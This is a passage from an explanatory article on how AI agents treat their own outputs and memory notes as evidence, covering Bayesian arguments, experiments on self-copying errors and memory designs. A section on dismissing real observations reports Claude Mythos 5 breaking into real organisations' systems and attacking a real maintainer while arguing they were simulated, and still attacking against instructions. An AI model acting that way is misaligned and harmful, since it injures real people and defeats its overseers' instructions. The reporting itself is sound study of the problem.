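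With conditioning, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of them, it played the same wrong machine in nineteen of twenty rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. With intervention, the model tried more machines at first, and in all three runs it was mostly playing the best one by the end.

Six runs only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains them. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one (0.6 against 0.1), so a model that treats its own choice as evidence multiplies the odds on that machine by six. A round without a payout should divide the odds by three (0.25 against 0.75). Together, the two updates double the model's odds on a machine that has just paid nothing. An agent that treats its own diagnosis as evidence can likewise become more confident in that diagnosis after a fix has failed.

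### When the error disappears

Conditioning on a model's own output does no harm when there is no hidden common cause. If someone tells the model where the prize is before it chooses, its choice adds nothing to what it knows, and both calculations give the same answer. Likewise, while the output of a disk check is still in the backup agent's input, the agent's own sentence about the disk adds nothing. But if a summary keeps that sentence and drops the check's output, the agent can again mistake its own sentence for evidence.

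Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible where observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and large where observations are ambiguous and the agent can't collect more. An agent can still treat its action as evidence about anything the action causes. If opening a box put the prize there, opening box 1 would show that the prize was in it. Similarly, deleting logs changes the free space on a disk, but writing a note about a full disk does not.

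In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are interventions, but standard prediction conditions on both. Ortega and colleagues argue that a word the model observes and the same word when the model produces it are best seen as two different symbols, since they call for different updates. This is the formal case for storing a record's origin, because the correct update depends on the origin, which can't be determined from the words alone.

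### The padlock experiment

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with language models. A model that can't identify who wrote a research paper outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. At the next step, its input contains the statement that Maxwell is the author, and the model may treat this as established and elaborate on it.

Researchers tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, in a game with a padlock. The padlock had 15 switches and opened when they matched a secret code. A player flipped one switch per turn. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The model learned from the games of experts who knew the whole code and never flipped a switch unnecessarily. It could learn the first ten positions but not the last five. It could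 also learn that the lock opens once an expert has finished with the last switches.

When the model played, it had to guess those switches, and it then expected the lock to open as it would have for an expert. The researchers compared its predicted probability of success with the correct probability using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The divergence was 1.3863, about the same as for a model that is certain of an event with a true probability of one quarter.

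Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own games, labelling a game as a failure if the lock stayed shut. The divergence fell to 0.1773, but the share of games in which the model found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training corrected the model's predictions about the results of its actions, but it couldn't supply the five missing positions. The expert games still helped, since a model trained only on random play found the code in 0.05% of games.

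The lock's real responses corrected the model. In the new games, the model's choice of switches was unrelated to the secret code, so ordinary prediction gave the same result as the do-operator. Douglas and colleagues prove that this kind of training works in general, provided that the environment sets the hidden facts independently of the model and returns the real outcome. If the games had instead ended with the success that the model expected, training on them would have strengthened the delusion. Ortega and colleagues warn of the same effect when a language model's own text is added to its training data.

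### Rereading an answer

Today's assistants have been trained extensively on their own outputs. Douglas and colleagues expect such training to reduce these delusions, but they did not test full-scale language models. Two other studies suggest that some of the problem remains.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and then asked it again. In one condition, the model received no new information in between. When its first answer was hidden, its second confidence had an average error of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high on average, and it never changed its answer. Simple copying does not explain this, because when the researchers replaced the model's answer to a very easy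 question with a wrong one, the model changed it about three quarters of the time.

The effect vanished when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. But when another model's advice contradicted Gemma's hidden first answer, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. An agent that mistakes its own old guess for someone else's report could therefore abandon a well-founded belief.

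In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, six open models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the confidence measure. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency. The researchers suggest that a model trusts its own process and so assumes it had good reason to give the answer.

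That inference would be reasonable for someone who remembered a decision but had forgotten the reasons for it. Here it was false, because the researchers had presented each of the four options of a multiple-choice question in turn as the model's own answer. Only one option could be right, so the models' confidence in the four should have added up to no more than 100%, but it added up to between 198% and 315%. When the options were in the user's message instead, the total was still too high, at 135% to 243%.

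Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. If the agent has a memory, the application should ask in a separate call that it doesn't save. Otherwise the transcript would attribute the agent's guess to the user.

### What calculation can teach

People learn from doing a sum, and engineers learn from simulating a bridge, so it seems that an agent's own output can sometimes count as evidence. Bayes' rule in its standard form describes a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. No real agent has done this, so calculation and simulation can give a limited agent good reasons to change its beliefs.

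In the backup example, suppose the agent has records showing that the disk had 90 GB free before the last twelve backups and that a backup usually takes 8 GB. If all twelve were the usual size and nobody freed any space, they needed 96 GB, so the disk must have filled up. The agent hadn't done this calculation when it settled on 0.2. If it is 60% confident in those assumptions and would otherwise stay at 0.2, its new probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. The increase is justified because 0.2 was inconsistent with what the agent already knew.

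The calculation shows that a full disk follows from certain assumptions. It does not support those assumptions any further, so the 40% doubt about them carries over to the result. Repeating the calculation changes nothing unless the first attempt contained a mistake. Similarly, running a simulation with random elements a thousand times gives a more precise estimate of what the simulator predicts, but if the assumed size of a backup is wrong, it is wrong in every run. Looking at the disk, however, can show that the assumptions were false.

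A simulator's assumptions can be hard to see in its output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a language model that simulates a computer environment for agents to practise in. The model's instructions forbid inventing unsupported files or values. But when the real environment would reveal existing content that the model cannot determine, the model must "produce plausible content in the observed format" and record the uncertainty. The observation itself must look exactly like a real one and carry no commentary. If an agent found a full disk in such an environment, that result would be the simulator's guess, and a memory that saved only the observation would lose the record of that uncertainty.

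Generated text can give an agent real information if it is based on someone else's observations. A simulator built from thousands of backups that the agent never saw contains some of the information in those backups. The agent's own old guess can also preserve information from evidence that has since been lost. If the log is gone, the note "the disk might be full" still indicates that the agent once saw something suggesting it was. On average, the note can't contain more information than the log did, and three copies of it are no stronger evidence than one, because agreement between records counts as evidence only to the extent that their origins are independent.

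### Dismissing real observations

The opposite error is to treat a real observation as invented or simulated. The agent then applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio near 1 when the true ratio is high, so it fails to learn from what it observed. A backup agent that attributed the write error to a test would leave a failing drive in service.

Google's Gemini 3 showed a mild form of this problem in November 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy first used it without internet access. *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, from Digital Watch, reported that the model rejected the date until it could look up live information. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images from 2025, it called them fabricated. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing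 reasons why I must be trying to trick it". If a trickster would also supply convincing articles, their likelihood ratio is close to 1, and showing more of them won't help. A search that the user doesn't control is harder to dismiss as a trick. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the same tendency in editing work, where the model's reasoning treated a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI as fiction.

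Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases with worse consequences. Claude models in security exercises were told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions made it reasonable to start with a high probability of a simulation, but Claude Mythos 5 also used worthless evidence to keep that probability high. It took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that they were staged, although real systems would have shown the same date. It also dismissed genuine security certificates because it did not recognise who had issued them. The model had noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it never reconsidered whether it was. When outside systems reacted to its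 actions, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked the real maintainer of a software project and described that person as simulated. The UK AI Security Institute examined the model's stated reasons in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency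 to complete the task.

They also replayed the incident in a safe simulation, adding evidence to the summary the model resumed from. With about four added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise. When it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every observed run, even with sixteen additions. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Accurate records in an agent's memory may therefore lead to accurate answers without changing what the agent does.

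A model that suspects its tool results are fake is sometimes right. In a related set of tests, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true because the researchers had simulated the environment. To find out whether a model can tell real results from invented ones, a developer has to test it on both, and it is much safer to do this with harmless tasks. Even a well-founded belief in a simulation may not justify a dangerous action, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation still has a one in twenty chance of harming someone real.

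## Predicting how errors spread when an agent rereads its own notes

An agent that counts its own old guess as fresh evidence grows more confident each time it rereads that guess. If it also saves a new note each time, the number of notes containing the guess grows too. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models this loop and measures it in language models. The paper's agent answers a question from a sample of its notes, then adds the answer to the store as another note. The store is append-only, so nothing is ever deleted.

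### One step of the loop

Suppose someone asks the backup agent every morning why the first backup failed. Each time, the agent retrieves some of its notes on the question, answers, and saves the answer. The false share of the store, f, is the fraction of its notes that are false. If 10 of the agent's 20 notes wrongly blame a full disk, f is 0.5.

The next answer adds one note. If it has a 0.7 chance of being false, the expected number of false notes rises to 10.7 and the total to 21, so the expected false share is 10.7/21, or 0.510. With a 0.3 chance, it is 10.3/21, or 0.490. For a store of n notes and a chance p of a false answer, the rule is:

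expected change in f = (p − f) / (n + 1)

The false share, f, therefore tends to rise when the agent's error rate, p, is higher than f and to fall when p is lower. An agent that is wrong 30% of the time will tend to lower the false share in a store that is 50% false and raise it in one that is 10% false.

The chance p depends on which notes the agent retrieves. Chen and colleagues describe this with a copy function, γ(φ), the chance that the agent writes a false note when a fraction φ of the retrieved notes is false. Averaging γ over all the sets of notes the agent might retrieve gives p. They measured γ directly by recording, at each step, how many of the retrieved notes were false and whether the answer was false.

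### When a rare error spreads

Suppose 1 of the agent's 100 notes is false and the agent retrieves 8 notes at random at each step. It reads the false note in 8% of steps. The store grows by 1% per step, so the number of false notes must also grow by 1% to keep the same share, which is 0.01 new false notes per step on average. This happens if the agent copies the false note one in every eight times it reads it, because 0.08 × 0.125 = 0.01.

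When an agent retrieves k notes at a time, an error spreads if the agent copies a single false note among them more than 1/k of the time, and fades if the rate is below that threshold. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. The calculation assumes that the agent makes no new mistakes and that false notes are so rare that it seldom retrieves two at once.

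The threshold falls as the agent retrieves more notes, because each error then has more chances to be read. But the extra true notes may make the agent less likely to copy the error, so retrieving more notes can help or harm.

### Why runs end near one extreme

Chen and colleagues tested the loop on invented facts, such as a company's revenue of 68.91 million, and paired each with a false version that differed by one digit. In the main experiment, nine of the ten starting notes were false. At each of 150 steps, a model received eight notes drawn at random and answered a plain question, with no warning that the notes might be wrong. Five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters did this 44 times each.

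Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the notes false, 39 with less than a third false, and 8 in between. On average, 79% of the notes were false at the end, but only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of that average. In a smaller test, Google's Gemma 3 27B started with only one false note in ten. Its 20 runs ended with 46% of notes false on average, but none finished between 31% and 51%. A developer who monitored only the average would see a moderate problem, when half of the stores were nearly clean and the other half contained mostly false notes.

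No store could become entirely false, because each kept the one true note from the start. The highest possible share of false notes was 159/160, or 0.9938, and several runs reached it. Chen and colleagues write this maximum as (n − 1)/n. Their introduction defines n as the number of notes retrieved, but with eight retrieved notes the formula would give 0.875. It gives 0.9938 only if n is the size of the store, 160.

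The next table shows how often each model wrote a false answer, depending on how many of the eight retrieved notes were false. It also shows how many of each model's runs ended mostly false.

| Model | 2 of 8 false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs ending mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 13% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
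| Phi-4 | 6% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 4% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Copying rises with the number of false notes, and this feedback makes the runs diverge. A run with a few more false notes than another is more likely to produce a false answer next. To check that the feedback caused the divergence, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a coin that came up false 30% of the time whatever the notes contained. More than a third of those runs ended between 35% and 50% false.

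A small early difference can decide the outcome, as two of Gemma's runs show. Both began with the same mix of notes, about different invented companies, and in both the model first retrieved seven false notes and one true one. The store ended 7% false in the run where the model answered correctly and 99% false in the run where it copied the falsehood. In 12 of the first 15 runs of the main experiment, the store's direction after two steps matched the final outcome.

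Chen and colleagues have no explanation for why the runs commit so early. One note changes a store of ten far more than a store of 150, but two of their findings suggest that the small size of the early store isn't the reason. They calculated that a run could in principle still reach either extreme until step 49, and they found that starting with 80 notes instead of 10 hardly narrowed the spread of outcomes.

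The middle columns of the table probably understate copying. When a model kept copying, its store stayed mostly false and it rarely drew a mixed sample, so most mixed samples come from runs that were already recovering. In a separate test, Gemma started with half of its notes false, and 15 of 20 runs ended with mostly false notes, which is not what one would expect from the 3% in the table.

Copying also varied greatly from topic to topic. When Chen and colleagues simulated the loop with a copy function measured on three topics, they predicted that 8.5% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but 68.2% did. With a copy function measured on all 44 topics, they predicted 61.4%. When they measured copying on half of the topics and predicted the other half, the average error across models was 7 to 8 percentage points. A developer who wants to predict errors this way therefore has to measure copying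 on dozens of topics.

### Real facts and larger models

A model's training data can't contain the revenue of a company that doesn't exist, so nothing from training contradicts the nine false notes. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 36 real capital cities and two of the 8-billion-parameter models, Granite and Ministral. The false notes named the capital of a different country.

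The models resisted false notes better when they already knew the answer. If all eight retrieved notes were false, they copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of cases they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best, compared with 100% for invented facts. When nine of ten starting notes were false, about one run in six ended mostly false, compared with about three quarters of runs when the same two models were given invented facts. An agent's notes about its own work resemble the invented facts because they record things the model could not have learned in training, such as why last night's backup failed.

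Chen and colleagues also used the real facts to test the threshold. In 360 runs that started with one false note in ten, they checked whether the model copied a lone false note more than one time in eight. This correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 runs, or 98%. But only about 19 of the 360 runs ended mostly false, so someone who always predicted a fall could have been right up to 95% of the time. They also measured each copy rate in the same run they used it to predict. The threshold fits these runs well, but nobody has yet shown how well it forecasts new ones.

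Chen and colleagues expected fewer than half of the runs with frontier models to end mostly false. When the facts were invented and nine in ten notes were false, all 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 20 runs of GPT-4o ended that way, or 85% overall. A summary figure in the paper gives 78.6% for frontier models, but that percentage matches the result for the small open models, 173 of 220 runs. Stronger models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, but greater ability would not help much, because nothing in the notes shows which of two revenue figures is correct.

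### Four interventions

Chen and colleagues tested each of four changes to the loop on the five open models, initially with three runs per model. With so few runs, the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

The first was to check facts at different times. Under each schedule, the software added a verified true note instead of the model's answer in 15 of the 150 steps. Without any checks, 47% of runs ended mostly false. This fell to 20% when the checks came in the first 15 steps, 33% when they were spread evenly, and 40% when they came in the last 15 steps. With 45 late checks, 47% of runs still ended mostly false. The three schedules ranked in the same order in later experiments with 44 runs per model and more checks.

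Arithmetic explains much of this advantage. Adding 15 true notes to a store of 10 notes, 9 of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding them to a store of 145 notes that is also 90% false lowers it only to 82%. Early checks also change what the model reads, and therefore writes, in every later step. For the backup agent, checking the disk once on the first morning would help more than checking it many times after a month of notes that give a full disk as the cause.

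The second change was a consistency test, which saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved notes. When one starting note in ten was false, the test helped or did no harm in all five models. When nine in ten were false, it rejected true answers and saved false ones, and every model's store ended 99.3% false. The test counts several copies of one mistake as independent evidence. It is a simple version of the rule that *ConsistencyGate* (2026) proposes, and Chen and colleagues used it to challenge the idea that such a rule is always a safeguard. They do not claim that the result applies to richer rules, such as those that also weigh how recent or useful a note is.

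The third change replaced one of the eight retrieved notes with the agent's own previous answer. With few false notes at the start, this helped or did no harm in four of five models, although that result did not hold in one of the three sets of runs. With many false notes, it made no clear difference in four models and made one worse.

The fourth change added a mark of origin to every note. Chen and colleagues expected this to reduce copying when most notes were false, but it reduced the number of runs ending mostly false in only two of five models. One model's copy rate fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. They then made the marks agree with the truth, contradict it, or vary at random. The marks helped only when they agreed with the truth. Random marks led to results closer to those of misleading marks than to those of accurate ones.

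Labels can still help, despite the limit this result shows. Most of the original notes in the experiment were false, so a label saying that a note was original gave no reason to trust it. In the backup example, however, a note labeled as the output of a disk check is usually more reliable than one labeled as a guess. An agent can benefit from such labels to the extent that they track reliability in its own records, and if the model takes them into account.

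### How the agent chooses its notes

The results above apply to notes drawn at random, but most agents search for the notes most similar to the question. Chen and colleagues tested similarity search with small open models and invented facts. When one note in ten was false at the start, it reduced the share of runs that ended with mostly false notes from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, it raised that share from 93% to 100%.

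In a preliminary check, similarity search returned the same eight notes at each of 59 consecutive steps, whereas random sampling never repeated a selection. An agent that keeps reading the same notes tends to keep giving the same answer, so the store shifts towards whichever answer those notes support. Similarity search cannot select for true notes because the question contains no part of the answer, and the true and false versions had almost the same similarity score.

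Removing duplicate answers from the search results made the outcome worse for the mostly clean stores, 90% of which ended up mostly false. This may be because the single false note then appeared beside a single true one, with no sign that more notes supported the truth. But irrelevant notes filled most of the other places in the results, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of removing duplicates.

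These shifts are large enough that a developer should not apply the 1/k threshold to an agent with similarity search. The experiments also repeat one question 150 times and add no new observations apart from the verified notes. A working agent may ask a question only twice, or run a command that answers it.

### Stores that replace old records

In an append-only store, true notes can dilute an error but never remove it. Many memory systems instead overwrite old records, and the errors in these systems may settle at a steady level. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory with four slots for each task: the most efficient successful attempt, the first success after a failure, the failure that has proved most useful, and the latest failure. A new attempt can replace the contents of a slot but can't add a fifth slot.

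Suppose that at each update a clean slot has a chance a of becoming bad, and a bad slot has a chance b of becoming clean. The share of bad slots, s, stops changing on average when as many slots go bad as recover:

(1 − s) × a = s × b, so s = a / (a + b)

If a good slot has a 2% chance of going bad at each update (a) and a bad slot has an 8% chance of recovering (b), the share of bad slots settles at a/(a + b), or 20%, whether the memory started out clean or full of errors. A bad slot lasts 12.5 updates on average. Yang and colleagues prove that the same formula gives an upper limit on the share when a is the highest possible chance of going bad and b is the lowest possible chance of recovery. They write a as γ, which is unrelated to the copy function γ in Chen and colleagues' model.

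A "bad" slot in Yang and colleagues' proof contains a memory that appears to help but does not, though what it states may be true. Their system retrieves several memories at once and raises all their scores when the agent succeeds, so a useless memory's score can rise because it was retrieved alongside a useful one. They did not measure a or b, which would require running tasks with and without each memory.

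Researchers tested how well RoMeRL removes damaged memories by replacing them. They deleted the useful content from 10% of the first round's memories but kept the titles, so that searches would still find them. After ten rounds, 0.15% of the memories in RoMeRL were damaged, compared with 1.02% in MemRL, a system that keeps adding attempts. RoMeRL had replaced most of its damaged memories within three rounds. In MemRL, new memories diluted the damaged ones, but some damaged memories also multiplied, because an agent that retrieved an empty memory saved another empty one.

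The steady level depends on bad records having a real chance of being corrected. If the agent consults its memory while rewriting it, this chance may shrink as errors accumulate. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined an agent that rewrites its whole memory at every step. In one run that they analysed claim by claim, false claims survived the rewriting even though the agent had received observations that corrected them. This shows that rewriting doesn't guarantee correction, though one run can't show how often false claims survive.

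*MemDoctor* (2026) deliberately distorted values in the memories of a 30-billion-parameter model during conversations that included images. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distorted values were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record.

Errors can also fade without disappearing. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 conversations in which they inserted a false answer into the model's memory, the user's next question, or both. The error's influence generally declined over later turns, but it lasted longer when the error had entered through memory. Sometimes the error no longer appeared in the model's ordinary replies, but a direct question still brought it out. A developer who reads only the agent's ordinary replies could therefore conclude too early that an error is gone.

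Replacing notes instead of appending new ones can delete the truth. In Chen and colleagues' append-only stores, the true notes remained even when 90% of the notes were false. Four models answered correctly only 13% to 23% of the time from a single random sample. But when each model answered from eight separate samples, at least one answer was correct for 63% to 75% of the questions. Someone who audits such a store can still find the original observation, which would be lost if the store had overwritten it.

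Neither design makes it safe to save everything. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a driving agent that learned from its own past attempts with one whose retrieved examples were always correct. When the first agent saved every attempt, it fell further behind the other as its memory grew. When it selected strictly which attempts to save, it started more slowly but overtook the other agent after about 2,000 attempts. Deleting a bad record may also come too late if the agent has already drawn a general rule from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape later attempts and re-enter memory as a new rule.

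## Deciding which generated content to store

Deleting a bad record can come too late, so it is better to keep it out of memory. An admission rule is the test a record must pass before the software writes it to memory. Observed records rarely need a strict test, because the software can copy a tool's output or a user's message word for word. Generated content is harder to judge. Whenever a backup fails, the lesson "after a write error, check the free space" could save the backup agent time, but "after a write error, delete old logs" could destroy evidence.

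A designer can keep all generated lessons out of memory and have a model write new guidance for each task. The alternatives are to store lessons that other models have reviewed, or to store whatever passes an automatic test.

### How a deleted rule can return

A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results from one attempt at a task. Many agents also store rules that a model has inferred from trajectories. A wrong rule can do harm whenever the agent retrieves and follows it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes a less direct harm called error reproduction, in which the agent follows a wrong rule and its behaviour leads a model to infer the same rule again.

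Suppose the backup agent has stored the rule that deleting old logs fixes write errors. After the next failure, it deletes some logs, and the following backup succeeds because the network connection has come back. The stored trajectory shows a deletion followed by a success. A model that searches this trajectory for lessons may well conclude that deleting logs fixes write errors, even if someone has removed the original rule.

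The paper splits the risk into three probabilities. Each time a model infers a rule, there is a chance q that it is reading trajectories produced under a faulty rule. If it is, there is a chance α that the new rule is faulty too, and then a chance η that the software stores it. The chance of all three is:

q × α × η

With q = 0.4, α = 0.5 and η = 0.5, one inference in ten adds a faulty rule descended from an earlier faulty rule. A strict admission rule lowers η. Excluding trajectories that faulty rules have influenced lowers q, but this requires a record of which rules the agent was reading during each attempt. Deleting the original faulty rule does not change the trajectories it has already influenced.

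The evidence that agents reproduce errors in this way is still thin. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make both the ancestor and its descendants look harmful. The researchers also don't report how many rules were in each group.

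### Keeping trajectories and discarding guidance

The paper's proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores trajectories and their outcomes but no inferred rules. For each new task, the agent can read up to five similar trajectories directly or have a model turn them into one of three kinds of guidance: action patterns from successful attempts, a general plan based on successful attempts, or a list of mistakes to avoid based on failed ones. When the task ends, the software stores the new trajectory, its outcome and which of the four options was used, and discards any guidance.

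To choose an option, the software looks up as many as ten similar past tasks. Each past attempt has a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if a model had to write guidance. Each option then receives a score:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past tasks found, and n is the number of those in which the agent used the option. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. The second term encourages the agent to try options with little history. With ten past tasks, it adds 0.54 to an option used twice and 0.38 to one used four times.

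The researchers tested the method in three text simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Trajectories | Stored rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
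|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
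| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Temporary guidance came first in eight of the nine rows. The exception is Gemma on ScienceWorld, where storing both trajectories and rules did better. Gemma also did slightly better on ALFWorld with Reflexion, an older method that stores written reflections on past attempts (98.0% against 97.3%). Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Overall, temporary guidance averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone.

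Llama-4-Scout's score with both kinds of memory is hard to interpret. It solved 7.2% of the ScienceWorld tasks, fewer than the 9.4% it solved with no memory. But it made only 1.15 model calls per task on average, compared with 5.25 with trajectories alone, so it must have ended most tasks almost immediately. The researchers did not establish why, and the low score may have little to do with false rules.

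A more direct comparison changed only whether the software discarded the guidance or stored it for later tasks. Storing it lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell by 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points, respectively, on the same benchmarks.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, reached a similar conclusion with a different system, which also stores raw trajectories and has a model write guidance once the task is known. When they stored model-written lessons instead of the trajectories, success rates fell by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points on ALFWorld and by 6.8 to 8.2 on WebShop. Lessons written in advance may omit what later tasks need. In one example, the model used the same stored trajectory to write advice about heating food for one task and about where to put an object for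 another. The approach requires an extra model call for every task. On airline and retail customer-service tasks, neither their system nor the other memory methods clearly beat an agent without memory.

Anti-Persistence also relied on benchmark results to determine whether each attempt had succeeded, which a working agent often can't find out. Zhou and colleagues had the model judge its own attempts at the task and stored only those it judged successful. This worked better than storing every attempt with a label for success or failure. Still, if the model wrongly judges that it has fixed the backup, the failed repair is stored in memory as an example to follow.

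Discarding guidance prevents its direct reuse but does not break the loop completely. If the backup agent deletes logs because of temporary guidance, the stored trajectory still contains the deletion and any explanation the agent gave for it. The next model to read that trajectory can infer the same guidance again.

The method also gives up the benefit of correct rules. In a small test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules that another model had written for the test, and 20% with incorrect versions of those rules. The difficulty is selecting the right rules. Having GPT-5.5 screen each rule before storage raised a rule-storing agent's success on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. The researchers give no error margins for these tests.

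### Storing lessons that other models have reviewed

When an agent reflects on its own work, it can turn a mistake into advice. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, give the example of an airline agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the system rejects the payment, the agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, still using the forbidden payment method.

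Zhu and colleagues call this a self-confirmation trap. The trap requires both a mistake during the task and a stored lesson that endorses or excuses it. An accurate note that the system rejected the certificate could be useful and would not be a trap.

Their method, Execute-Distill-Verify, separates the work among three models:

- **Execute:** Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
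- **Distill:** A third model compares the four trajectories with the task's rules and the feedback from its tools. It proposes one to three lessons and the conditions under which they apply.
- **Verify:** The two models that attempted the task separately review each lesson against the same evidence. The software stores a lesson only if both approve it.

Three people assessed stored lessons from retail customer-service tasks without knowing which method had produced them. When a model reflected on a single attempt of its own and stored the result directly, 22% of its lessons were traps. The share was 11% when a model compared four of its own attempts, and 5% with Execute-Distill-Verify. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons each method stored, so the absolute numbers of traps are unknown.

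A separate test of the review stage used a pool of candidate lessons, 80% of which were correct. After both reviewers voted, 96.5% of the accepted lessons were correct. The reviewers rejected 88% of the wrong lessons but kept only 82% of the correct ones. With either reviewer alone, about 90% to 92% of the accepted lessons would have been correct.

Requiring a second reviewer's approval helps only if that reviewer rejects some of the wrong lessons the first one accepts. One reviewer accepted 40% of the wrong lessons and the other accepted 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same wrong lesson in 0.40 × 0.32, or 12.8%, of cases. The measured figure was 12%, so their mistakes overlapped no more than chance would predict. Other pairs of models may share more of their mistakes.

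The reviewers also have weaknesses that this figure may not reflect. Both attempted the task, so they may approve a lesson because of a misunderstanding from that attempt. Their instructions put the official rules and previously stored lessons in the same field, so a reviewer could mistake an error in an old lesson for a rule. They read the evidence but never re-run the task to see whether a lesson works.

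Zhu and colleagues then tested how much harm the remaining traps do. They selected new tasks for which the agent's search returned a confirmed trap, and ran them with that lesson intact, removed or corrected. Each condition had 60 runs.

| Lesson | Runs repeating the mistake | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The model repeated the mistake in 30% of runs even without the lesson, so the stored advice had reinforced an existing tendency. This may be why a correction helped more than removing the lesson. The table covers only cases where a trap had already turned up in the search results, so it doesn't show how much traps reduce success across all tasks.

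On customer-service tasks that the agents had not seen while building their memories, Execute-Distill-Verify averaged a success rate of 85.1%. An agent without memory achieved 76.4%, and one that stored lessons from its own single attempts achieved 76.5%, so unreviewed reflection barely helped here. Comparing four attempts by the same model raised success to 81.1%.

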